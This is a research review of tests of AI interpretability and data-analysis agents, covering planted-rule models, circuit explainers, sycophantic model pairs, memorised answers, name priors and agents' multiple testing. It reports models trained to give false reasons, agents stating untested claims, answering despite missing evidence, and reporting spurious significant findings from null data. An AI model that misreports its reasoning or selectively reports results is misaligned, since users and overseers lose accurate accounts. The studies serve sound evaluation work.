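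Each copy learned its own decision tree of depth 1 to 4. In a tree of depth $d$, every path tests the same $d$ fields, but the order and thresholds can differ between paths. The remaining fields are irrelevant. The researchers discarded any copy that followed its tree on less than 95% of new inputs and trained another.

A third of the copies also learned to give the true reason after each answer, for example that oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that used entirely different fields, such as the user's authorisation and trust score. The rest learned to answer without giving a reason.

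The explainer was GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model. It received ten randomly chosen inputs with the copy's answers, sometimes with one extra piece of information, and wrote a rule to explain those answers. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. Zhong and colleagues call the explainer an agent, but it wrote each rule in one attempt and could not choose inputs or run code.

The researchers gathered one kind of extra evidence by prompting the copy with its own answer and the word "because" and letting it continue. The other kinds came from inside the copy. Gradient attribution measures how strongly the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each input word, and adds this up for each field. Relevance patching, or RelP, refines this by changing how the calculation runs backwards through the network. The logit lens reads the middle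 layers as if they were the final one. Circuit tracing draws a graph of how internal parts influence one another as the copy computes its answer.

The table gives the percentage of the copy's answers that the explainer's rule predicted correctly. Most of the 90% confidence intervals are about two percentage points either way.

| Evidence besides the ten examples | No reason | True reason | False reason |
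|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity of internal activity to words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| *No language model:* vote among trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |
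| *No language model:* nearest example | 65.1 | 64.7 | 66.0 |

Asking the copies was the best method when they told the truth, 8.8 points better than the examples alone, but it was slightly worse than not asking when they lied. RelP helped in all three conditions, by between 3.7 and 6.4 points. Most of the other internal methods made little difference, and circuit tracing sometimes made results slightly worse. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly reports that interpretability agents got no clear gain from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

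### Why the best method changes

Zhong and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for much of this. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy on new inputs of the best possible predictor that has the ten examples and the stated reason, and $A_1$ the accuracy of the best one that has the internal evidence as well. The bound is

$$A_0\le A_1\le A_0+\sqrt{I/2}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I$ measures how much the internal evidence adds to what is already known about the copy's answer to a new input. If the model's stated reason reveals the rule, that rule determines the answer to every new input, so $I$ is zero and even a perfect internal method adds no information. If the reason is false or missing, there is still something to learn from the internal evidence. Testing an internal method only on truthful models, or without asking the model for its reason, can therefore give a misleading picture of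 whether the method is useful.

The false reasons lowered GPT-5.1's score by only 1.9 points. It also had ten real answers to check them against, and a false rule will usually contradict some of those. The false reasons still misled it somewhat, since its rules mentioned the decoy fields 21.8% of the time, against 15.2% expected by chance.

The bound does not explain why gradients helped when the other internal methods did not, so Zhong and colleagues examined the importance scores that each method gave to the five two-valued fields in the car models. They measured what explained the variation in those scores. Whether a field was in the planted rule explained 55.5% of the variation for RelP, 19.0% for plain gradients and 2.3% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 46.8%. A car model represents the brand of every car in its input, whether or not the brand affects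 its answer. Most of the methods picked up this representation, but gradients measure a field's effect on the answer, so an unused field gets a low score.

This resembles the question about SHAP from the start, and the test contains a useful warning about attribution too. Knowing which fields matter turned out to be much easier than knowing the rule. Zhong and colleagues scored the choice of fields by F1,

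$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the named fields that are in the rule and $R$ the share of the rule's fields that the explainer named. With depth-4 trees and no stated reason, RelP raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%. Accuracy on new inputs rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%, when a coin would get about half right. An attribution gives no thresholds and doesn't show how the fields combine.

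Depth 4 was probably too hard for anyone with this evidence, because such a tree has sixteen endpoints and ten examples can reach at most ten of them. With only three examples instead of ten, RelP's advantage grew to about ten points in the conditions without a true reason, and with more examples the gaps narrowed. Internal evidence is therefore most valuable when queries are scarce, but a bank with its own model can usually run plenty. Zhong and colleagues themselves used queries to establish which fields each copy really used. They changed one field 10,000 times with the others held fixed, and counted it as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time. An agent that could do the same would have found the right fields every time. Zhong and colleagues name adaptive querying as a next step.

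Two fixed procedures used the same ten examples as GPT-5.1. One copied the answer of the nearest example and scored eight to ten points lower than GPT-5.1 with examples alone. The other generated 200,000 random decision trees, discarded those that got any of the ten examples wrong, and took a vote among the rest. It scored two to four points higher than GPT-5.1 in every condition. This program had an advantage because it was written for rules that are trees of depth 4 or less, and GPT-5.1 was not told that the rule was of this kind. Still, that correct assumption and about forty lines of ordinary code seem to have been at least as useful as GPT-5.1's reasoning.

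### What an automated search added

Zhong and colleagues then used a real agent, Claude Code, to improve the explainer. It wrote and tested 78 versions in about 25.5 hours, at a cost of around $600, using only car models that gave no reason. It soon adopted RelP, then added a comparison of each field's values in the yes and no examples, and later added code that proposed simple candidate rules.

On the car models, accuracy rose from 80.7% with RelP to 82.7%, and F1 rose from 80.1% to 85.0%. Accuracy rose from 79.2% to 80.6% on the film and policy models, and from 78.7% to 79.5% on models with false reasons. Most of these accuracy gains are within the margin of error. The agent discarded more than 45 ideas, including several based on sparse autoencoders and attention, and never found a new source of information about the copies.

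When the agent tested on four models at a time, it noticed that identical code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in another, so it switched to a slower test on forty models. This was a good decision because most of its improvements would otherwise have been smaller than the noise.

### Explaining the parts of a circuit

The agent HYVE chooses its own experiments, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (June 2026) tests it on small transformers with planted answers. Transformers are the type of network behind language models. Their attention heads carry information from one position in a sequence to another, and their MLPs transform the information at each position. A circuit is the set of heads and MLPs that together perform a task.

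The planted rules began as 84 short programs in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A compiler turned each program into a transformer, which earlier researchers then retrained so that its weights looked natural while each part kept its function. The new study added a written description of each of the 163 components' roles and left out two well-known circuits that a language model might remember from publications.

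One circuit computes the fraction of letters so far that are x, so the sequence c, x, a produces 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP marks each x, and an attention head in the next layer averages the marks. HYVE, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the MLP's output for x differed sharply from its output for other letters, and guessed that the MLP detected x. To test this, it swapped the outputs for x and another letter, and the network behaved almost exactly as if the letters themselves had been swapped. HYVE had more trouble with the head. One description correctly identified it as computing the running fraction, but wrongly described it as attending mainly to the x's, when it attends equally to all the letters so far.

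HYVE received the circuit's location and five examples of inputs and outputs. It had to choose one of five role labels for each component, describe each component, and state the whole circuit's task. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the descriptions as wrong, partly right or right, and the researchers kept the lower score. On a sample, the judges' scores agreed well with people's.

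| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct statement of task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Hypothesis follows from observations (0 to 2) | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.41 |
| Plan tests the hypothesis (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
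| Code runs without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The role-label scores look better than they are, because most components of each type share one label. The label is "mapper" for 72 of the 120 MLPs and "aggregator" for 32 of the 43 attention heads. Somebody who gave every component the most common label for its type would score 64% without looking at the network. The descriptions are a harder test, and no language model scored above 0.59 on them.

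The study scored each stage of the investigation separately and did not assign each wrong explanation to a single cause, but the weak points are fairly clear. For the three stronger language models, the hypothesis followed fully from the agent's observations in 16 of the 17 components that a researcher checked. These hypotheses were reasonable given what the agent had seen, though not necessarily correct. The main problems came later, in planning and running tests. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code runs failed, mostly because of simple errors such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. For example, a plan might remove a component to show that it mattered without testing what it did. HYVE could try up to five times at each stage, so a failed run did not always mean a failed test. The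 plan scores deserve less weight than the others because they come from the same 17 components and the two human raters agreed only moderately.

Testing did help. When the researchers removed only the validation stage, the share of correctly stated tasks fell from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 83% to 69% with Gemini. With GPT-5.4 it fell only from 63% to 60%, perhaps because so many of its tests had never run properly. Each comparison is between two versions of the same agent, and the reduced version still ran code to observe the network.

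The researchers also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, which used the same Claude Sonnet 4.6 but without HYVE's fixed stages. It stated the task correctly as often as HYVE did, 76.7% of the time. In 15 cases it altered a component to test its effect, in 12 it only observed the network, and in 4 it never loaded the network and worked out the task from the five examples. A correct statement of a circuit's task is therefore poor evidence that the agent understands how the circuit performs it.

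In a last trial, HYVE explained ten components involved in adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary language model. Four were included as traps because their activity looked relevant but removing them made little difference. Human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and only 1 of Gemini's. Gemini had been the best at describing the planted circuits, but here it often mistook a signal that accompanied the answer for a cause of it. This was a small test, with ten components from one model, but the reversal suggests that a ranking on planted circuits may not carry over to ordinary models.

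### Telling two models apart from their weights

An agent may also give a wrong explanation for a right answer. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) trained three pairs of copies of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model. In each pair, one copy learned to answer correctly and the other to repeat whatever answer the user suggested. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of both, randomly labelled X and Y, and had to identify the sycophantic copy and say where in the network the two differed. It could analyse the weights with code but not run the models.

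Claude chose correctly in all six attempts, two for each pair. Kundu then checked the attention heads Claude had named on 200 prompts that Claude had never seen. A head passed if its attention to the user's suggestion was at least 0.10 higher, and at least twice as high, in the sycophantic model as in the other model. None of the six passed. When Claude could also run either model on its own texts and see the attention patterns, it again chose correctly six times, and all six heads passed.

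The check was somewhat unfair to the first set of answers. Claude had claimed that those heads copied answer labels, and a test of where a head attends can't show what it copies. Kundu did not remove the heads to see what would happen. There were also only three pairs, and both attempts at each pair named the same head, so the result is closer to three correct choices than six. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

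### The missing comparison

None of these tests compares an agent with SHAP on an ordinary tabular model, such as a forest trained on loan records, and no published study seems to have done so with a planted rule. The closest studies compare agents with algorithms on other tasks. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) compares a language-model agent with algorithms that select queries, using CodeARC's Python functions. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) compares agents based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a standard fixed algorithm at identifying which variables in a dataset cause which others, a task that involves no trained model.

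The models in *Pando* read tabular data written as sentences, and gradient attribution, like SHAP, is a fixed method. But *Pando* drew the numeric fields uniformly from set ranges, so it did not test correlated features, such as income and home value, which cause much of the difficulty for SHAP. A direct comparison would also have to specify who turns SHAP's numbers into a prediction about the next applicant that can be scored. If a language model does that, the test compares an agent with a one-shot explainer that has SHAP. If nobody does, SHAP can be scored only on naming the right features, which was the easier half of the problem even at depth 4.

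## Does an agent report what it measured or what it already believed?

An agent's explanation can come from its experiments or from what its language model learned in training, and the finished text often doesn't show which. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues studied this problem in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* by building an agent that seemed to match human experts, then looking for reasons to distrust the match.

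### Repeating six published analyses

Like HYVE, which explained circuits with planted answers, this agent works out what each part of a language model's circuit does. One circuit in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the recipient's name, "Mary". Earlier researchers identified 18 attention heads in this circuit and sorted them into six groups. For example, "name mover" heads copy the recipient's name to the end of the sentence, and another group keeps them from copying the giver's name.

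Haklay and colleagues took six such analyses from the literature. Two covered the Mary-and-John task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M, another small language model. The other four covered ranges of years, acronyms, the colours of objects and the contents of boxes. The circuits had between 8 and 64 components.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic has since surpassed. It received the list of components and 20 example sentences, and had to find out what each component did. It had four tools. One showed which earlier words an attention head drew on, and another showed which next words a component's output favoured. A third replaced a component's output with its output on a different sentence and showed how the prediction changed. The fourth numbered the words in a sentence so that the agent could specify words when using the other three.

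Afterwards Claude grouped the components by their descriptions, and GPT-5, as judge, matched each description to a published one. The agent analysed every component three times, making 6,382 tool calls in all, or 14.2 per analysis on average. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones, though rarely for a whole circuit. But a one-shot explainer did about as well. This was the same Claude model, writing each description in a single pass from the same tools' results on ten of the sentences.

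The agent appeared to gain nothing from choosing its own experiments, but the published analyses may be a poor way to measure the benefit. HYVE stated fewer tasks correctly when researchers removed its validation stage.

### Errors in the yardstick

Published work labels one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is still a strong tendency, because the head could attend to many other tokens in each passage. But an agent careful enough to question the label would have lost marks.

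A larger example comes from the box task, in which prompts list the contents of several boxes and then ask about one of them. The published analysis describes 40 heads as "value fetchers", which find the object in the right box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues ran all 40 on 500 prompts. By their figures, only 12 attended most to the correct object more than half the time, and the rates for individual heads ranged from 2% to 90%. The label may fairly summarize what the heads do together, but it doesn't accurately describe many of them individually.

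### What the agent did along the way

A score for the final answer also leaves out the investigation. When the agent studied head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, one of the published name movers, it tried sentences with other verbs, with three people, and with companies in place of people. It reported that the head picks out the person who isn't performing the action and doesn't respond to companies. The judge only had to choose among six published descriptions, so this extra finding earned no credit.

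In the same report, the agent claimed, without ever testing it, that a specialisation in human names "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions follow predictable patterns. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. The scoring did not penalise this claim either, although a reader would find it hard to tell apart from the measured findings around it.

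Studies that examine the whole record of an agent's work find more problems. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) found that, on scientific tasks that depended on forming hypotheses, agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%. Changing the prompts and tools around the language model did not remove the pattern.

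### Recited and guessed explanations

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, without any tools. Claude listed the heads by layer and number. In the answer they reproduce, it put 16 of the 18 heads in the right groups, left out the other two, and wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

Nothing in the agent's work showed that Claude recognised the task. Claude never mentioned it during the analysis, and it mostly used its own terms instead of the published ones. Its explanations also contained mistakes, even though it could have recited most of the answer. One of the few clues came from the one-shot explainer, which used the published term "name mover" to describe a head.

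On the box task, Claude always said it did not know the published study, but it then often sketched a similar algorithm. In this algorithm, the network links each object to its box, stores the link, finds the box named in the question and outputs its object. Most programmers would guess the same. A simple task has few sensible solutions, so an informed guess is often right, and removing published circuits from a test doesn't prevent guessing.

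An agent could explain ordinary tabular models as well by guessing as by measuring. Most credit models probably treat a past default as a bad sign, so an agent that says so will usually be right without running anything. But an agent that guesses would fail on an unusual model.

### Mixing noise into the results

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them. For each tool they shuffled the numbers in the result, for instance by giving each word's probability to some other word, and then returned the mixture

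$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original result}+\alpha\cdot\text{shuffled result}.$$

The noise level $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the results are intact, to 1, where they are pure noise. The researchers tested both the agent and the one-shot explainer on the Mary-and-John circuit at seven noise levels, with three runs at each. Accuracy hardly changed up to $\alpha=0.7$ and fell sharply beyond that.

The fall shows that Claude used the experimental results and did not answer purely from memory. The prompt identified the head it was examining, but if Claude had simply recalled what it knew about that head, noise would have made no difference.

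The flat stretch is harder to interpret. Suppose a tool gives "Mary" a probability of 0.90. At $\alpha=0.7$, "Mary" keeps 0.27 and a random word gets 0.63. The random word changes from one sentence to the next while the recipient's name recurs, so a careful reader could still see what the head does. Claude may have done this, or it may have remembered the answer and used the weakened results as confirmation. Both would produce the same flat line, as Haklay and colleagues acknowledge.

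The sharp fall also doesn't show that memory played no part when the results were clean. Pure noise replaces real evidence with false evidence, which may have led Claude to abandon something it remembered. A useful control would be to repeat the test on a circuit that Claude cannot have read about, such as a planted one. If accuracy there also stayed flat up to 0.7, memory would not be needed to explain the flat stretch.

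### Swapping components

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely affect the network. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what information it passes on. The test swaps each set between two heads and measures how much the network's next-word probabilities change on 40 examples. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

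A good grouping puts heads close to others in their group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If $a$ is a head's average distance to the others in its own group, and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, the head's score is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads. It omits the task on ranges of years, where all the attention heads belong to a single published group.

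| Circuit | Random groups | Expert groups | Agent, average run | Agent, best run | One-shot, average run | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
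| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

The agent and the one-shot explainer both beat random grouping on every circuit, but their average runs usually fell short of the experts. The agent scored higher than the one-shot explainer on two circuits and slightly lower on three. So its experiments gave it no clear advantage on this measure either, and this time a faulty published label can't explain the result.

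In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groupings. The two measures were almost unrelated for the Mary-and-John circuit in Pythia-160M.

The swap test is less helpful for telling whether an agent measured something or already believed it. The score doesn't depend on the descriptions, so a sensible group scores equally well whether its label is true or false. An agent that recited the expert groups from memory would do well, and so might an ordinary clustering program that worked from the distances and explained nothing. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

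### The pull of feature names

An agent explaining a tabular model can guess an explanation from the column names alone. If a feature is called "income", the agent can assume that higher values are safer before anyone has run the model. An agent studying a circuit has to remember a publication or guess an algorithm.

One-shot explainers can report a prior belief even when the right answer is in their prompt. In one of the predictions about students that He and Martens studied, a lack of family support had counted in the student's favour, but the language model wrote that it had counted against the student.

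Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much variable names influence language models' numerical predictions. They used formulas from science and engineering, such as one for how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, saw five examples in which depth and width were equal, so the models could not tell from the numbers which mattered more. They then predicted the bending for unequal values. When the researchers swapped the two names, the predictions usually reversed too.

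Ma and colleagues then replaced the examples with ones that contradicted the relation the names suggested. They scored the predictions from +1 for the textbook relation to −1 for its reverse. Five contradicting examples brought the score to −0.86 when the inputs had neutral names, but only to −0.24 with their real names. Among the language models, the names affected Gemini 3 Flash's predictions the most and DeepSeek-V3.2's hardly at all.

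Those language models couldn't run code. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (Yang, 2026) tested four agents that could, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one task, they analysed 20,000 synthetic health records to decide whether an exposure causes throat cancer. The data stayed the same, but the exposure was labelled alcohol, COVID-19 vaccination or "X". The agents found harm most often for alcohol and least often for vaccination, in line with beliefs Yang had measured beforehand. Tasks on election fraud and military forecasting gave the same ordering.

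Code did not prevent this, because the agents decided what to calculate. Yang had built a harmful effect into the records. An analysis that adjusts only for facts from before the exposure recovers the effect, but one that also adjusts for later medical visits can hide it. When Yang gave the agents fewer choices, the differences shrank but did not vanish.

If an agent raises one applicant's debt ratio from 0.30 to 0.50 and changes nothing else, the predictive model's output doesn't depend on what the agent believes about debt. But the agent still chooses which applicants to test and when to stop. If the first three results fit what it expected, it may stop before testing an applicant whose result contradicts that expectation.

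### Reversing the evidence

One way to separate measurement from belief is to change the evidence and see whether the agent's answer changes to match. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* for agents that analyse biological data. They took 18 questions, such as which gene identifies a certain type of cell, and prepared three versions of the data for each: one with the evidence intact, one with it removed, and one with it reversed so that a different answer became correct.

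Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the original questions correctly, and 83% correctly with no data. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent was right on the original data, changed its answer or raised a warning when the evidence was missing, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. Only 41% of answers met all three conditions.

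In one run, the researchers had deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but still gave it as the answer, calling it "the only option left", and received full marks on the benchmark.

Zhang and Li also show why no score based on a single run can detect this. Any record of an agent's work could have come from either of two agents, one that would change its answer if the data changed and one that would not. Because the record is the same in both cases, any judge must give both agents the same score. The same limit applies to the comparison with published circuits, and it is why the noise test needed several versions of the same results.

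Names were a large part of the problem. On ten tasks about genes, the agents followed the reversed evidence in 58% of runs when they could see the gene names, and in 93% when the researchers hid them.

The corresponding test for a predictive model is to reverse the model instead of the data. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on records from a large stroke trial, with 25 named inputs such as age and level of consciousness. In eight copies they reversed one established risk factor. If $f(x)$ is the original model's score on the log-odds scale, and $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with that factor at its reference value, the altered model returns

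$$f'(x)=f(x)-2\,[f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}})].$$

A factor that used to raise the score by 1 now lowers it by 1, and patients without the factor keep their old scores.

GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, could query the altered models but not see inside them. It found seven of the eight reversals in all three attempts and missed only the smallest. So familiar names did not stop a strong agent from noticing that a model treats a danger sign as a good sign.

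However, the prompt had asked the agent to list effects that contradict medical knowledge. A doctor who only asks why a patient received a high score gives no such hint, and the agent might then explain the score with ordinary medicine. The request may also have encouraged false alarms. Of 113 reports of a wrong direction that Liu and Yang could check, 22 were correct on average and 29 were correct for some patients. The check could not find the other 62 reported effects in the model. A script written to look for the planted flaws found all eight reversals, but it had a list of the risk factors and their normal directions.

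Liu and Yang always showed the real feature names, and Zhang and Li hid names but did not study predictive models. No published study seems to have tested agents on a predictive model with its feature names hidden, though this would be easy to do. One could give an agent a loan model in which higher income raises the risk instead of lowering it, once with the real column names and once with letters, and ask for a plain explanation each time. If the agent found the reversal only when the columns had letters, the real names had misled it. If it missed the reversal both times, its search would be at fault.

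Hiding names makes more sense in a test than in everyday use. Names help an agent decide where to look, and Ma and colleagues found that, on 20 scientific datasets, names greatly improved predictions made from only five examples. It may be better to let the language model use names when it proposes a hypothesis, and then use a fixed check to decide whether the hypothesis holds.

*Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (2026) tests a language-model system on wildlife observations altered so that 77% of the fungi appeared in spring. The model still proposed that fungi peak in autumn, and a statistical test on held-out data rejected the idea.

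### Accepting false readings

An explainer can also rely too heavily on its evidence. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) studies a program that estimates electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation to match. Every hour, a language model received the program's estimate, the latest reading, the forecast and the action taken, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

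For ten hours, the researchers added 600 megawatts to each reading, as an attacker with access to a sensor might. The program's estimate drifted by up to 490 megawatts, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. Three models that are now old, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model, each explained the program's ten actions. None of the 30 explanations pointed out a discrepancy, called a reading suspicious or recommended a check. In one case, actual demand was 52,180 megawatts but the reading was 52,780. GPT-4o described the program's decision to increase generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick", which matched the program's estimate but not the actual state of the grid.

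Raval and colleagues acknowledge that these results have limits. They tested only one size of error, which was not far above the program's usual error of 403 megawatts. They did not check whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught that error, so it may have been too small for anything to detect. The language models were told to focus on practical implications, "not the math", and each explanation covered a single hour with no history. The researchers also counted only clear warnings, not milder doubts about a reading. They have not yet tried asking the models whether the reading fits the program's previous estimate.

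## Can an agent find a pattern that is not there?

Even when every reading is accurate, an agent can reach a false conclusion by making many comparisons and reporting the most striking one. Suppose an agent is looking for groups of applicants for whom a bank's model makes unusually many mistakes. It divides past loans by age, region, occupation and so on, and tests 20 groups. Each test produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the group were really no different from everyone else. By convention, a p-value of 0.05 or less counts as significant. If none of the groups differs and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is

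$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

If there are no real patterns, 100 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 have an over 99% chance of producing at least one false finding. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 groups, each would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less, and the chance of any false finding would drop to just under 5%. But the correction requires knowing how many tests were run, and a user who reads one paragraph about one group doesn't know that number.

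In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code behavioural data on 100 people and asked whether there were any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and led with the strongest result, that people with more education had fewer leisure activities per month ($p=0.019$). That p-value is for a single test, but even ten variables would make 45 pairs, and 45 independent tests on noise would produce at least one p-value that low 58% of the time.

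### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

An agent that runs only one test can have the same problem if it chose that test after looking at the data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent studying whether a higher minimum wage changes employment. The agent chooses to focus on teenagers rather than adults because teenagers' employment changed more. If the researcher had named teenagers in advance, the p-value would be valid, meaning it would fall below 0.05 in only 5% of datasets with no real effect. But a random fluctuation that makes the change among teenagers look large also makes the agent more likely to choose them, so the tests the user sees are an unrepresentative selection.

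Even a mild preference has a large effect. Suppose an agent reports a particular test with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is the test's p-value, and otherwise reports something else. When there is no real effect, $p$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Among the tests the agent reports, the proportion with a p-value of at most $u$ is then

$$\frac{\int_0^u(1-t)\,dt}{\int_0^1(1-t)\,dt}=2u-u^2.$$

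At $u=0.05$ this is 9.75%, nearly double the advertised error rate, although the agent never ran a bad test.

Gunsilius and colleagues observed the order in which agents work by having GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, analyse a famous dataset almost 3,000 times. The data come from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage, and neighbouring Pennsylvania. In the first tenth of its steps, the agent inspected the data in 94% of runs and was still setting up its software in the rest. It tried out an analysis before writing any script in 97.9% of runs. The prompt asked for the "most statistically compelling finding", which encouraged this behaviour, so these rates may not apply to a narrower request.

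The results also influenced the agent's choices. It could measure employment in several reasonable ways, and could include or leave out an adjustment for the restaurant chain. It chose each option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when that option gave the most significant result. A different language model still judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have found little to object to.

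Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged them to discuss how exploratory it was. GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 98% of the datasets, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 54%. The researchers also took data from three published studies and randomly reassigned or invented the treatment. Luna reported false findings in 97% of these cases.

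### Rerunning the agent to correct the p-value

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can forget a dataset and start again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure how strongly an agent's choice depends on the results.

1. The agent analyses the full dataset and reports a p-value, $u$, along with its code and a description of the hypothesis it tested.
2. The researchers draw many random subsamples of the data and run the finished code on each. They sort the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at most $u$, and unfavourable ones.
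3. They restart the agent with the original prompt on subsamples of both kinds and record whether it chooses the same analysis again.
4. If it does so at a rate of $a_1$ on favourable subsamples and $a_0$ on unfavourable ones, the corrected p-value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{u\,a_1}{u\,a_1+(1-u)\,a_0}.$$

If an agent chooses an analysis equally often on favourable and unfavourable subsamples, the p-value stays the same. In the restaurant data, Luna reported that the higher minimum wage had added about three employees per restaurant, with $p=0.0252$. It chose this analysis again on 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value to 0.043. The upper confidence bound is 0.052, so the finding narrowly fails a cautious test at the 5% level. Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no preference for favourable results on the same data. It declined to lead with the most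 compelling result because choosing the smallest p-value "from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

On the simulated trials with no effects, the correction cut Luna's false findings from 98% to 5.1%. It also made real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a single test chosen in advance detected the effect 79% of the time and the corrected test 49% of the time. For an effect of 9.6 points, the rates were 99% and 88%.

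The correction requires the agent to choose the same analysis again reasonably often. On the simulated trials, even with 640 reruns per dataset, Luna did so on only 10% of favourable subsamples and 0.3% of unfavourable ones, and in 19 of 99 datasets it never did. Open-ended requests are therefore both the riskiest kind and the hardest to correct. The correction also relies on the agent to describe accurately what it tested, an assumption Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". For the restaurant data, they had a stronger language model check the descriptions.

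Agents sometimes try to correct for multiple testing by counting the tests they ran. Given the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 analyses and applied a refinement of the Bonferroni correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Such a correction is valid only if the list of tests includes everything the agent might have reported on other data, and Sol listed only the tests it ran. Even with this incomplete list, the correction left almost no evidence for the finding, whereas the rerun method gave a p-value of 0.053.

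### Two sanity checks

*Inference After Coding Agents* corrects one p-value. A user may simply want to know whether to believe the agent when it answers "yes". *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing this by comparing the agent's answers on the real data with its answers on data that contain no pattern.

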